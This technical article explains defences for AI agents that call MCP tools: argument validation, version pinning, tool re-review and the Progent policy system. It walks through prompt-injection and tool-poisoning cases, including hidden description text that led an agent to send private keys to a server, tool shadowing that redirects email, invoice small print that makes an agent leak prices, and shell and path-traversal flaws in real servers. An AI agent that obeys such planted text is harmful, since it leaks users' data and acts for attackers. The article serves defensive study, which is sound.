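# Argument validation, server pinning and tool re-review as defences for AI agents

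## How an agent gets its tools, and where the three checks sit

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it act as well as write. The model only produces text. To search a mailbox or send a payment, it needs tools, which are functions that another program carries out for it. Often an outsider wrote that program and runs it. Agents usually connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call external tools, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. In October 2026, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted 49,562 records in the official public registry of servers in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*.

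Security advice for AI agents that use tools repeatedly recommends three checks. Argument validation means checking the values in a tool call against a schema (a machine-readable statement of which arguments a tool accepts and their types) and against further rules, before the call runs. Pinning means recording the exact version that someone approved and comparing later copies with it. In re-review, a person or a program decides again whether a changed tool may stay in use. All three are worth having, but an agent can still send a company's invoices to a thief through a correctly formed call to an approved, unchanged tool. This can happen because each check takes as input only part of what passes between the agent and its tools.

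### From a list of tools to a call

The Model Context Protocol specification, in *Architecture* (2026), divides the agent's side into a host and one or more clients inside it. The host is the application that manages the model and the user's permissions, and each client talks to exactly one server. A server is the program that offers tools and carries out the calls, and it can run on the user's own machine or on the internet. Many people use these words more loosely. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025), calls the whole application a client. In this handier sense, the client is whatever on the agent's side connects to servers, passes their tools to the model and sends the model's calls.

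Suppose a small company uses an AI agent as an office assistant. The agent has three tools: `search_mail(query)` finds messages, `read_invoice(id)` returns the text of an invoice, and `send_email(to, subject, body)` sends an email. A software vendor wrote the server that provides these tools. The company can install the server as a package on its own machine or connect to a copy that the vendor hosts. An employee asks the agent to find the latest invoice from the paper supplier and email the total to accounts.

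The client first has to learn which tools exist. It sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema. The full set is the server's manifest. The definition of `send_email` might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send an email from the user's account.",
  "inputSchema": {
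    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": { "type": "string", "description": "Recipient's address" },
      "subject": { "type": "string" },
      "body": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "subject", "body"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The client then places the definitions and the employee's request in the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. MCP does not specify how much of a definition must be included, but *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) notes that existing implementations include the full schemas.

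The model then writes a call, probably to `search_mail` with a query like "paper supplier invoice". The client puts the tool's name and arguments in a `tools/call` message and sends it to the server. The server runs the search, and the client adds the result to the context, where the model finds an invoice number, say 2087. The model calls `read_invoice` with that number, gets the text back, and writes a third call to `send_email`. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that defines these messages, says a person "should" always be able to refuse a call. This is a recommendation, not a requirement, and many agents run without anyone watching each step.

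By design, the full conversation stays on the agent's side, and a server receives only what it needs. So the vendor's server gets an address, a subject line and a body. It can check that `to` contains an email address, but it can't check whether the employee wanted the email to go there.

### An interface that is also text

In MCP, the model chooses a tool and fills in its arguments by reading natural-language descriptions. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) describes this as placing natural-language metadata in the control loop. Anyone who can write into a field that the model reads can therefore influence its decisions without changing any executable code. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) makes this point about both documents and descriptions. In ordinary programming, by contrast, a misleading sentence later added to an interface's manual has no effect on a program already running.

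Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, identify three places where a server's text enters the context. The model reads the tool's description while planning, the descriptions of individual arguments in the schema while filling in a call, and the tool's results after the call. The description field is free text with no restrictions on length or content. Shaikh and Montaruli also read the code of twelve popular agent frameworks and found no deliberate defence against harmful descriptions in any of them.

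A tool's definition can also include annotations, which are hints about its behaviour, such as that it only reads data or that its changes are destructive. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This is prudent, but it makes the hints least useful for untrusted servers, which are the ones a client most needs to know about.

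Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The security company Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), by Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, introduced the term tool poisoning for prompt injection placed in a tool definition. They connected Cursor, a widely used AI code editor, to a server with an innocent-looking tool for adding numbers. Text in the tool's description led the agent to read the user's private keys and a configuration file, and to send both to the server in an extra text argument. Two safeguards failed. The user never saw the whole description, and Cursor's confirmation dialog cut the arguments short, which hid the stolen data.

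In their second experiment, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected two servers, a trusted one with an email tool and a malicious one with a fake calculator. The result is a bigger problem for anyone designing a check than the result of their first experiment.

The calculator's description alone made the agent use the trusted tool to send mail to the attacker, whatever recipient the user had named. The agent never had to call the calculator. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. In the office assistant, a fourth tool from another server can redirect the mail even if all three definitions are accurate.

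### Four things that change separately

A tool is approved once and then used for months. The same notice from Invariant Labs named the exploit this allows a "rug pull", meaning a harmful change made to a tool after its approval. Drift is any change after approval, harmful or not. In the office assistant, four things can drift, and a change in one may not show up in the others.

The registry entry is the server's public listing. It holds a name, the location of a package or an internet address, instructions for running the server and a short description, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. The registry caps that description at 100 characters, and *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) warns against confusing it with the tool descriptions that a server sends. A publisher cannot change a published version of an entry and has to submit a new one, according to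 Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But the entry contains no tool definitions, so registry data cannot show that they have changed. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) treats this as the registry's most consequential gap. The registry's operators verify that a publisher controls the GitHub account or domain in the server's name, but they leave code scanning to package registries and marketplaces.

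The server's code can change next. A new release of the vendor's package might copy every outgoing email to a second address while leaving the three definitions unchanged.

Tool definitions can change without a new release, because a server composes its answer to `tools/list` when the request arrives. In a later demonstration by Invariant Labs, a malicious server offered a benign description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance document from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Willison noted at the time that some clients showed users the first description but did not alert them when it changed.

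That leaves the behaviour of a running server. If the company uses the hosted copy, the program runs on the vendor's machine. The vendor (or an intruder) can replace it overnight, and the client will still receive the old definitions.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

On 28 July 2026 the maintainers released a new version of the specification. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of the opening handshake between client and server, and of the session they could maintain afterwards. Each request is now independent and includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. A client can send a separate `server/discover` request to learn a server's capabilities in advance. The maintainers made these changes to help servers scale, since any running copy of a server can now handle any request.

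Several of the changes bear on the three checks:

- The answer to `tools/list` may no longer differ from one connection to the next, though it may still depend on the caller's permissions. Servers should also return tools in a constant order. The maintainers wanted lists that clients can cache, but a stable list is easier to compare with a pin too.
- Each list carries a lifetime, five minutes in the specification's example, during which a client can treat its stored copy as fresh. Clients can also subscribe to notices of a changed list.
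- Schemas may use any keyword of the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, the language in which servers write them, so a server's author has more ways to state limits on an argument.
- Over HTTP, the tool's name now travels in a header. A gateway between client and server can allow or block a call without opening the message.
- A server that has to remember something between calls gives the model an identifier, which comes back later as an ordinary argument. The specification's guidance is that the server should confirm on every call that the caller has a right to it, which adds to the work of argument validation.

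Signatures on tool definitions are absent from the list, and so is any built-in pin. *MCPThreatHive* had pointed to both omissions in April.

Adoption of the new protocol has been slow. Wang and colleagues probed the same 1,000 remote servers from the registry in October and November 2026, without logging in. Of the servers whose version they could observe, 79.7% answered only the old handshake in October and 72.9% in November. Of the 422 servers that began in the old-only group and remained observable, 27 had added the new protocol by November, 16 of them under a single domain. To reach a broad range of servers, clients will have to support both versions for some time.

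### Who the attackers are

In the simplest case, the attacker is the server's author. Shaikh and Montaruli assume an attacker who publishes a server, waits for the victim to install it, and then controls its descriptions and results, but cannot touch the user's messages, the framework's code or the model. Getting a server installed may be easy. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% included instructions to run code directly from a GitHub address with no integrity check.

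Other attackers take over a legitimate server. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, describes two hypothetical cases. In one, an intruder breaks into the maintainer's account six months after a developer approved the server. In the other, the intruder buys the server's domain name after the owner lets it lapse. The user does nothing wrong after the first approval in either case. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, add tampered installers and updates, and insiders who misuse legitimate tools.

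Another kind of attacker is an outsider who controls no server. Willison imagines a stranger sending a WhatsApp message to someone whose assistant reads messages through a legitimate server. The message contains instructions, and the same server has a tool for sending replies. For the office assistant, this attacker is anyone who can email the company an invoice. The code, the definitions and the server's behaviour are as the company approved them, so pinning and re-review have no change to detect.

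### The three checks on the office assistant

Pinning comes first, and it usually relies on hashes. A hash is a short value that a program computes from data. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives one that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A corrected spelling mistake and a planted instruction both cause a mismatch, so a mismatch alone doesn't show whether a change is harmful.

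When the company installs the vendor's package, the installer can compare the package's hash with the one on record. The hosted copy has no package to compare. When the client fetches the tool list, it can also hash the three definitions and compare them with the recorded hashes. The client has to do this before the definitions reach the model, since shadowing works even if the model never calls the poisoned tool.

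Suppose the hash for `send_email` no longer matches, and the new definition has an optional `bcc` argument. The vendor may have added it because customers asked for it, or someone may have added it to copy mail to a stranger. During re-review, the reviewer decides which explanation is more likely, and needs at least the old and new definitions side by side, preferably with the vendor's release notes and the code. *MCP-38* recommends that clients alert the user to such a change and require fresh approval.

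Argument validation runs last, after the model has written a call and before the server carries it out. Its input is the name `send_email` and three strings. The NSA guidance calls for checking such values against a schema, expected ranges and the context in which the server will use them. The schema can confirm only that there are exactly three strings. The company could add a rule that recipients must be in its address book. The specification makes servers responsible for validation, which gives little protection when the server's author is the attacker, so a careful company will also validate in the client or at a gateway.

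None of the three checks takes the text of the invoice as input. `read_invoice` returns the text, the client adds it to the model's context, and the model then writes the email.

| Check | Moment | Input | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning the server's code | At installation and at each update | The package | Is this the code that someone approved? |
| Pinning the tool definitions | When the client fetches the list, before the model receives it | Names, descriptions and schemas | Are these the definitions that someone approved? |
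| Re-review | After a mismatch or another sign of change | Old and new versions, with any notes or code | May the changed tool stay in use? |
| Argument validation | At every call, before it runs | The tool's name and the argument values | Do these values fit the schema and the further rules? |

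## Checking the arguments of a tool call

A model calls a tool by writing a short piece of text, which may be influenced by a stranger's email it has just read. Argument validation determines whether that text becomes an action. A thorough implementation parses the call, compares it with the schema, converts each value to one standard form, applies rules for the user and task, and then executes the call so that no value can be interpreted as a command. The schema comparison is easy because developers can use a library. They have to work out the later steps separately for each tool, and most of the disclosed flaws discussed below come from those steps.

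### From text to action

The call arrives as JSON, a text format for named fields and their values. A strict parser rejects text that is broken, far too long or ambiguous. JSON text is ambiguous when it contains the same field twice, because some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. If a call to send an email has two `to` fields, the gateway may check one address while the server sends the email to the other.

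The program then checks the parsed call against the schema for wrong types, missing fields and values outside the allowed set. JSON Schema accepts any field that the schema does not list unless the author sets `additionalProperties` to false. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that setting for tools that take no arguments, and it is good practice for other tools too. Without it, a call to `send_email` with an unlisted `bcc` field passes the check, and the server's code determines whether a hidden copy is sent.

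Since July 2026, schemas can also contain conditions. The Model Context Protocol proposal for the change lists if/then/else rules and combinations of several schemas. A payment tool could now require an approval number whenever the amount exceeds 1,000 euros. However, this makes a schema more like a small program that an outsider wrote and the client has to evaluate. The same revision introduced requirements for following references inside a schema and limits on the resources that combined conditions may use (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

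Standard forms are necessary because one thing can have many names. The path `/srv/invoices/../payroll` appears to be inside the invoices folder, but the two dots mean "go up one level", so it leads to payroll. A symbolic link, a file-system entry that points somewhere else, can also lead outside the folder, without any dots. The program therefore has to work out the final location before checking whether it lies inside the permitted folder. For an email address, the program separates the mailbox from the domain and writes the domain in lower case, since `EXAMPLE.com` and `example.com` are the same domain. It should then discard the original text and use only the standard form.

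The checker next applies rules specific to the user and the task. A schema is the same for every caller, so it can't reflect that this employee may write only to colleagues, or that this task involves a single payment. Typical rules are a list of allowed recipients or a spending cap. Some rules require the checker to keep track of earlier calls. For example, a cap of 500 euros per payment doesn't prevent twenty payments of 490 euros, so the checker also has to keep a running total.

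Execution is the last stage at which a value can do damage. Many servers start another program to do their work, and the quick way to do that is to paste the values into a line of text and pass it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Shells treat certain punctuation as the end of one command and the start of another, so a value containing it can introduce a new command. The server can prevent this by starting the program directly and passing it a list of separate arguments. Parameterised queries offer similar protection for databases. The server sends the command with placeholders and supplies the values separately, so the database never reads them as part of the command.

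### Who should check

The specification requires servers to validate all inputs, but only recommends that clients show the inputs to the user before sending a call. Putting the duty on the server makes sense because it can't be sure whether a request came from a careful client, an outdated one or someone's script. The server's side also has information that the client lacks, since only the machine that holds the files can find out where a symbolic link on it leads.

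User approval in the client is a weak substitute for argument validation. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven MCP clients. In two of them, Claude Desktop and Cline, the approval dialog contained every argument, but users had to scroll sideways to read the long ones. One demonstrated attack placed stolen credentials in the part that was out of view. Five of the seven clients also accepted tool definitions without any static validation, so a user can't assume that the client has checked the schema it is using.

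Unlike the server, the client has the user's request, so rules about the task belong on the agent's side. Path resolution and safe execution belong on the server. The schema comparison takes very little compute and can run in both places.

Some model providers offer schema-constrained generation, also known as structured outputs, which controls the format of a tool call but doesn't check whether its values are right. A language model writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time, choosing among candidates. With constrained generation, the provider's software removes every candidate that would break the schema, so the call has the right fields and types, as long as the provider supports the schema's keywords and the model doesn't hit its length limit before finishing. An attacker's address can still get through because it is a valid string. The constraint can even make the values slightly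 less reliable, because a model that hasn't found a required invoice number can't leave the field out and may invent one. The server can't tell how a model produced the call, so it still has to check the arguments.

### Three calls to `send_email`

The office assistant's original schema accepted any three strings. A tighter one could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
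    "to": {
      "type": "string",
      "maxLength": 254,
      "pattern": "^[^@\\s,;<>]+@[^@\\s,;<>]+$"
    },
    "subject": {
      "type": "string",
      "maxLength": 150,
      "pattern": "^[^\\r\\n]*$"
    },
    "body": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 5000 }
  },
  "required": ["to", "subject", "body"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The pattern for `to` requires one @ sign with text on both sides and excludes spaces and the separators that could turn one address into a list. The pattern for `subject` excludes line breaks, which can start a new field in an email's header. JSON Schema also has `"format": "email"`, but in the 2020-12 version validators treat `format` as an annotation by default, so it may not reject invalid addresses.

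The employee has asked the agent to email the total of the latest paper invoice to accounts. The company has a standing rule about its address book, and someone (or some program) adds a rule for this task:

```
every task:  forbid send_email when to is not in address_book
this task:   allow  send_email when to == "accounts@example.com"
otherwise:   block
```

The checker tries the forbidding rules before the allowing ones and blocks whatever matches neither.

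| | Malformed call | Forbidden call | Accepted call |
|---|---|---|---|
| `to` | A list of two addresses | `payments@example.net` | `accounts@EXAMPLE.com` |
| `subject` | Missing | "Invoice 2087" | "Paper invoice 2087" |
| `body` | "Total: 412.60 euros" | The whole invoice | "Total: 412.60 euros" |
| Schema | Fails: wrong type, missing field | Passes | Passes |
| Standard form of `to` | Not reached | `payments@example.net` | `accounts@example.com` |
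| Rules | Not reached | Not in the address book | Matches the rule for this task |
| Outcome | Error goes back to the model | Blocked | Sent |

A malformed call is probably accidental. Under the specification, the server reports a bad value as a tool result marked as an error, and the client should pass it to the model, which can then correct the call and try again. If the call is forbidden, an error message that explains the rule in detail helps the model complete a legitimate task, but it also helps a model that is following an attacker's instructions find a variant that passes the check.

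If the stranger had used the paper supplier's own address, which is in the address book, the standing rule would have let the call through. The default would have blocked it, because this task allows only accounts. The accepted call also had to be checked in its standard form, because part of the domain was in capitals and a plain text comparison would have blocked this legitimate email.

### Flaws in real servers

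The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) records publicly catalogued software flaws, each under a CVE number. Seven of these flaws, all in MCP servers, show what happens when a validation step is missing. One is in ios-simulator-mcp, which lets an agent operate a simulated iPhone. The other six are in the MCP project's own filesystem and Git servers, which are reference implementations meant as examples for other developers.

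| Flaw | What went wrong | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-52573, iPhone simulator | Values for a tap on the screen went into a shell command | Strict number types, and starting the program without a shell |
| CVE-2025-53110, filesystem | The server compared only the opening characters of a path | Comparing the path folder by folder |
| CVE-2025-53109, filesystem | A link led outside the permitted folder | Refusing the call whenever a check fails |
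| CVE-2025-68143, Git | The agent could create a repository anywhere | Confining the path to a permitted folder |
| CVE-2025-68145, Git | The server ignored its own limit to one repository | Comparing resolved paths with that limit |
| CVE-2025-68144, Git | Git read a value as a command-line option | Rejecting values that begin with a dash |
| CVE-2026-27735, Git | The agent could add files from outside the repository | Resolving each file path and confining it |

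The simulator flaw is the only one where a type check could have helped much. The simulator's tapping tool took two coordinates, a duration and a device identifier, and the server pasted all of them into a command line. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-52573 Detail*, published in June 2025, a prompt injection could lead a model to supply values that made the shell run other commands. A validator that accepted only numbers as coordinates would have rejected such text there. The device identifier is a string, though, so it needs a narrow pattern, or better, a server that doesn't use a shell at all. Version 1.3.3 fixed the flaw. In the other six cases the dangerous value was a path or a version name, which the server expected to be a string, so a type check would have accepted it.

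The filesystem server restricts an agent to folders that the user has chosen. Beber's *EscapeRoute* describes two ways around this restriction, both of which he reported in March 2025. One was a prefix flaw. The server accepted any path that began with the path of a permitted folder, so an agent permitted to use `invoices`, for example, could also reach a neighbouring folder called `invoices-private`. NVD's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* gives the same cause for this flaw.

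The link flaw is stranger, because the server had the right check but accidentally ignored its result. The server followed the link, found that the target was outside the permitted folders and raised an error. But the surrounding code treated any error at that point as a sign that the file didn't exist yet. For a new file it makes sense to check the parent folder instead, so the server checked the folder containing the link, found it acceptable and allowed the call. The developers released a fix on 1 July 2025, the date of GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025). During Beber's experiments, the model, Claude, had already entered the wrong folder when it compared its list of permitted folders with what it had just done and commented that this might be a security vulnerability.

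Git is a program that keeps the history of a project's files in a store called a repository. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* lists four flaws in the MCP server for Git. The Hacker News (2026) reported that researchers privately disclosed the three 2025 flaws in June 2025, and that versions 2025.9.25 and 2025.12.18 fixed them. One flaw was in a tool that could create repositories anywhere. The maintainers fixed it by deleting the tool, because the server was only supposed to work on existing repositories.

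The ignored limit is perhaps the most discouraging of the four for a user who had taken precautions. A user could restrict the server to one repository at startup, but the server didn't check later calls against that setting. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68145 Detail*, the fix resolves both the allowed path and the requested path, following any links, before comparing them.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) describes a similar flaw from February 2026, after all those repairs. The tool for adding files to a repository accepted relative paths to files outside it, and a later commit and push could have sent those files elsewhere. The server had been using a programming library that didn't enforce the repository boundary. Docker Scout explains that the maintainers switched to the Git program itself, which rejects paths outside the repository. This is often better than writing another check, because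 the same program then checks the path and uses it.

### Rules about the task

Fixing a path check stops a server from doing things it was never supposed to do. Stopping the email to `payments@example.net` is a different problem, because the tool is meant to send email. Shi, He and colleagues built and tested a system for this problem in *Progent* (2025, revised May 2026). The system sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules.

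Like the two `send_email` rules above, each Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. A condition can test whether an argument equals a value, exceeds a limit, belongs to a list or matches a text pattern, and rules can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. After a block, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or send the model a message to try something else. The rules are written in JSON Schema, and Progent checks calls without using a language model.

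A language model drafts the initial rules so that nobody has to write a policy by hand for every request. It works from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside data. The model can propose changes to the rules as the agent works, which some tasks require. For example, if an employee asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list in an email, nobody can tell which tools it will need until it has read the email.

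A stranger's text can reach the model at this stage, so Progent treats loosening and tightening differently. Write A(P) for the set of all calls that a policy P allows. A proposed policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that every call the new policy allows was already allowed under the old one. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true, goes through the tools one at a time. It looks for argument values that P′ would accept and P would not. If there are none, the change is a narrowing. If there are some, it is an expansion and needs approval. A change from "any colleague" to "only accounts" goes through at once, while adding a stranger's address triggers a request for approval. Between approvals the set of allowed calls can only shrink or stay the same, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

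The system was tested on two collections of simulated tasks and attacks. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack messages, travel bookings and office work, and Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten other scenarios. The attacks in both are prompt injections in tool results. The attack success rate is the share of these attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

| Test | Agent's model | Who controlled the rules | Without Progent | With Progent |
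|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | Model, with every change approved | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | Model, initial rules only | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | Model, with a person reviewing | 39.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | Model, with every change approved | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | Model, with every change approved | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | Model, with every change approved | 70.3% | 3.9% |
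| ASB | GPT-4o | People, by hand | 70.3% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that agents completed ordinary tasks about as often with Progent as without it, with at most a marginal drop for some models. Under attack, agents completed more tasks with Progent. The study also compared Progent with a simpler defence that picks the necessary tools for each task and removes the others. With that defence, more attacks succeeded and agents completed fewer tasks, because it had to allow or remove `send_email` as a whole. This comparison is the best evidence in the study that it is worth checking a call's arguments as well as which tool the model has called.

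The headline attack success rate of 1.0% comes from a setting in which a simulated careless user approved every expansion, so monotonic confinement gave no protection. The figure measures how well GPT-4o, a model from 2024, writes rules, together with strict enforcement of those rules. This is encouraging in one way, because careless approval is common, but the mathematical guarantee does not cover the configuration that produced the figure. When Progent refused every expansion instead, the attack success rate was slightly lower.

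The tests also suit this kind of defence. An AgentDojo attack typically tries to make the agent do something the task doesn't require, such as pay a stranger, and task-specific rules are good at blocking that. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because they consider attacks within the task's permissions beyond Progent's scope. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think even a person would struggle to identify these without knowing which tools to trust.

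The model that drafts the initial rules reads the tool list, and Shi and colleagues treat this stage as free of hostile text. Over MCP, however, a stranger may have written one of the tool descriptions, and a poisoned description could influence the rules before the first tool call.

Shi and colleagues also tested three attacks that assume knowledge of the defence and target its rule updates, again with every expansion approved. Two added fixed wording that asked the model to loosen the rules, and the third used AgentVigil, a program that automatically searches for effective injections. All three raised the attack success rate only marginally. I expect a determined outsider would do somewhat better than the two fixed wordings, since the designers of a defence are rarely its strongest attackers. Still, these attacks targeted the weakest part of the system under its most permissive setting.

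*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* is less reassuring about the rules themselves.

This 2026 analysis points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. It also points out that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax a restriction. The check on expansions addresses this last problem only if somebody reads the requests.

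### Where argument checks break

A rule that has to serve every task usually allows too much, because it must permit whatever any task might need, but a rule for one task can block a step that nobody foresaw. Suppose the employee writes, "Reply to whoever sent the latest invoice." The recipient's address is in the untrusted email, so a rule drafted from the request alone cannot contain it, and the task stops unless somebody approves the address. In the AgentDojo tests only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so the burden on a person was light, but each expansion required a judgement about where an address had come from.

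A check can also fail when the checker reads a value one way and a later program reads it another way. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, places this in an old family of attacks, in which web filters fail because they read a page's code differently from the browser that displays it. The `send_email` schema has a small example in its `subject` pattern, which ends in `$`. JSON Schema recommends JavaScript's rules for text patterns, under which this `$` matches only at the very end of the text. In Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so a validator that uses Python's rules would accept a subject that ends with one. A file path can also pass the check and then lead somewhere else, if someone replaces a folder with a link before the server opens the file.

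A company that allows an agent to run only Git may still be allowing more than it intends, because permitted programs can have powerful options. The Git server's tools for comparing and switching versions passed their values directly to the Git program, which treats a value that begins with a dash as an option. One such option makes Git write its output to a file, which an attacker could use to overwrite files. Avoiding the shell doesn't prevent this, because Git itself interprets the value. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025), the fix rejects values that begin with a dash and then confirms that the value names a real version in the repository.

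In the extreme case, the argument is a program. *MCP Tools*, by Beretta, Carlock and Pease, gives the example of a tool whose single argument is a shell command, which the server runs unchanged. The specification's examples include a tool that takes a complete database query. Parameterised queries don't help when the model writes the whole query, and a schema can confirm only that the query is a string. The practical answer is to offer narrower tools, such as `read_invoice(id)`, and to give the server a database account that can read only the necessary tables.

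Even narrow tools still have free-text fields. Beretta and colleagues made a code-formatting tool with an extra `context` argument and used its description to request the conversation history and details of the user's environment. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, filled the field with the operating system, the list of files, part of the code and the tools available to it. Beretta and colleagues warn that a suggestive argument name may be enough, even without a request in the description. All of these values are valid strings. A length limit reduces how much can leak in one call, and a search for known passwords may catch some of it, but neither establishes whether the text belongs there. The `body` of the office assistant's email has the same problem, because a message to the accounts department with the right total and a thief's bank details satisfies the schema and both rules.

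## Why a well-formed call to a permitted tool can still do harm

An employee asks the office assistant to tell the paper supplier that the company will pay invoice 2087 on Friday. The supplier is in the address book, and the rule for this task allows the agent to write to it. But somebody at the supplier has put small print in the invoice that asks any AI assistant to look up what the company pays other paper merchants and to mention it in the reply. The agent searches the mailbox, finds three rival invoices and writes this call to `send_email`:

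```json
{
  "to": "orders@paper.example",
  "subject": "Invoice 2087",
  "body": "We will pay on Friday. Our other quotes are 388, 395 and 401 euros."
}
```

The call has three strings of acceptable length and an allowed recipient, so it passes the schema and both rules. But the supplier can learn from the email how far it can raise its prices. On another day, the employee might have asked for the same email to push the supplier into a better offer.

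### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy described this kind of failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file for its debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same folder and which the user had no permission to change, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

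In the office assistant, the agent is the deputy. It has the employee's access to the whole mailbox, while the supplier can only send invoices. Hardy's remedy was to have the user pass a permission along with the file name, so the compiler would open the debugging file with the user's authority and the statistics file with its own. This works for a compiler because its code keeps the two file names separate. A language model receives the employee's request and the invoice as one stretch of text, and the call it writes carries no record of which part prompted it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, concludes that "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone".

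### Two histories, one call

Argument validation is limited because a validator's decision depends only on the tool and its arguments. The history *h* is everything before a call: the user's request, the tool results and the model's earlier output. The agent's next call is *c(h)* = (*t*, *a*), where *t* is the tool and *a* is its arguments. A validator is a function V(*t*, *a*) that returns "allow" or "block".

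Let *h*₁ be the harmless history, in which the employee asked for the comparison of prices, and *h*₂ the harmful one, in which the small print did. If

c(h₁) = c(h₂) = (t, a),

then V(c(h₁)) = V(c(h₂)), because a function gives the same output for the same input. The validator has to allow both emails or block both. A stricter rule can turn two allowed emails into two blocked ones, but it can't separate them.

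Suppose this exact call is harmful in a share *p* of the cases where it arises. A validator that allows the call is wrong with frequency *p*, and one that blocks it is wrong with frequency 1 − *p*. No validator can have an error rate below the smaller of the two. For an ordinary email to a regular supplier, *p* is tiny, so any validator that lets the office function will allow it.

This argument applies only when the attacker's call is one that some harmless history would also produce. Hardly any harmless history ends with a payment to an unknown account, and task-specific argument policies do well against such payments. Attacks that stay within the task's permissions are harder to stop. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested narrow permissions on AgentDojo, partly by simulating a model entirely under an attacker's control. It attributes 14 cases, 78% of those in its breakdown, to attacks whose type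 of action was indistinguishable from that of the legitimate task. Checking the exact values might have distinguished some of these attacks from the legitimate task, since two payments can have different recipients.

Giving a check more information helps only if that information differs between the two histories, because otherwise the check cannot tell them apart. A check on the agent's side can receive the whole history, including that the request for prices came from an invoice, while a check on the server cannot. Somebody still has to write a rule that uses this fact, and some desirable rules cannot be enforced by monitoring an agent as it runs.

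In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that observes each step of a program and can stop it before the next one can enforce only safety properties. These are policies whose every violation happens at a definite moment and can't be repaired afterwards. "Send no outside email after opening the payroll" is a safety property, and to enforce it the monitor only has to remember whether the agent has opened the payroll. "Resolve every incident ticket eventually" is not, because an open ticket might always be resolved later.

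In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) avoid this by checking an agent's entire plan before it starts. They wrote seven policies for a security team's agent, such as getting human approval before cutting a computer off from the network. For each policy, they also wrote an unsafe plan that breaks it. Their checker caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL, a defence that evaluates each call when it happens, caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose the policies to fall outside what CaMeL can enforce, so the score doesn't measure how often such plans occur. A monitor that remembers earlier calls would also be enough to enforce several of the policies, including the one on approval.

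"No secret influences this email" is harder still. Suppose the agent reads a confidential cash forecast and then writes "We will pay on Friday." Nobody can tell from this one run whether the forecast made a difference. The test is to imagine a second run with a different forecast and everything else the same. If the agent would then have written "We will pay in March", the forecast influenced the email. Stated for every pair of runs π and π′ that the system can have:

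if public inputs(π) = public inputs(π′), then public outputs(π) = public outputs(π′).

Michael Clarkson and Schneider later named conditions of this kind hyperproperties. An ordinary property classifies each run as good or bad, but a hyperproperty applies to a set of runs, because any one run may look acceptable by itself. Since a language model's output is partly random, the comparison has to be between the probabilities of different outputs.

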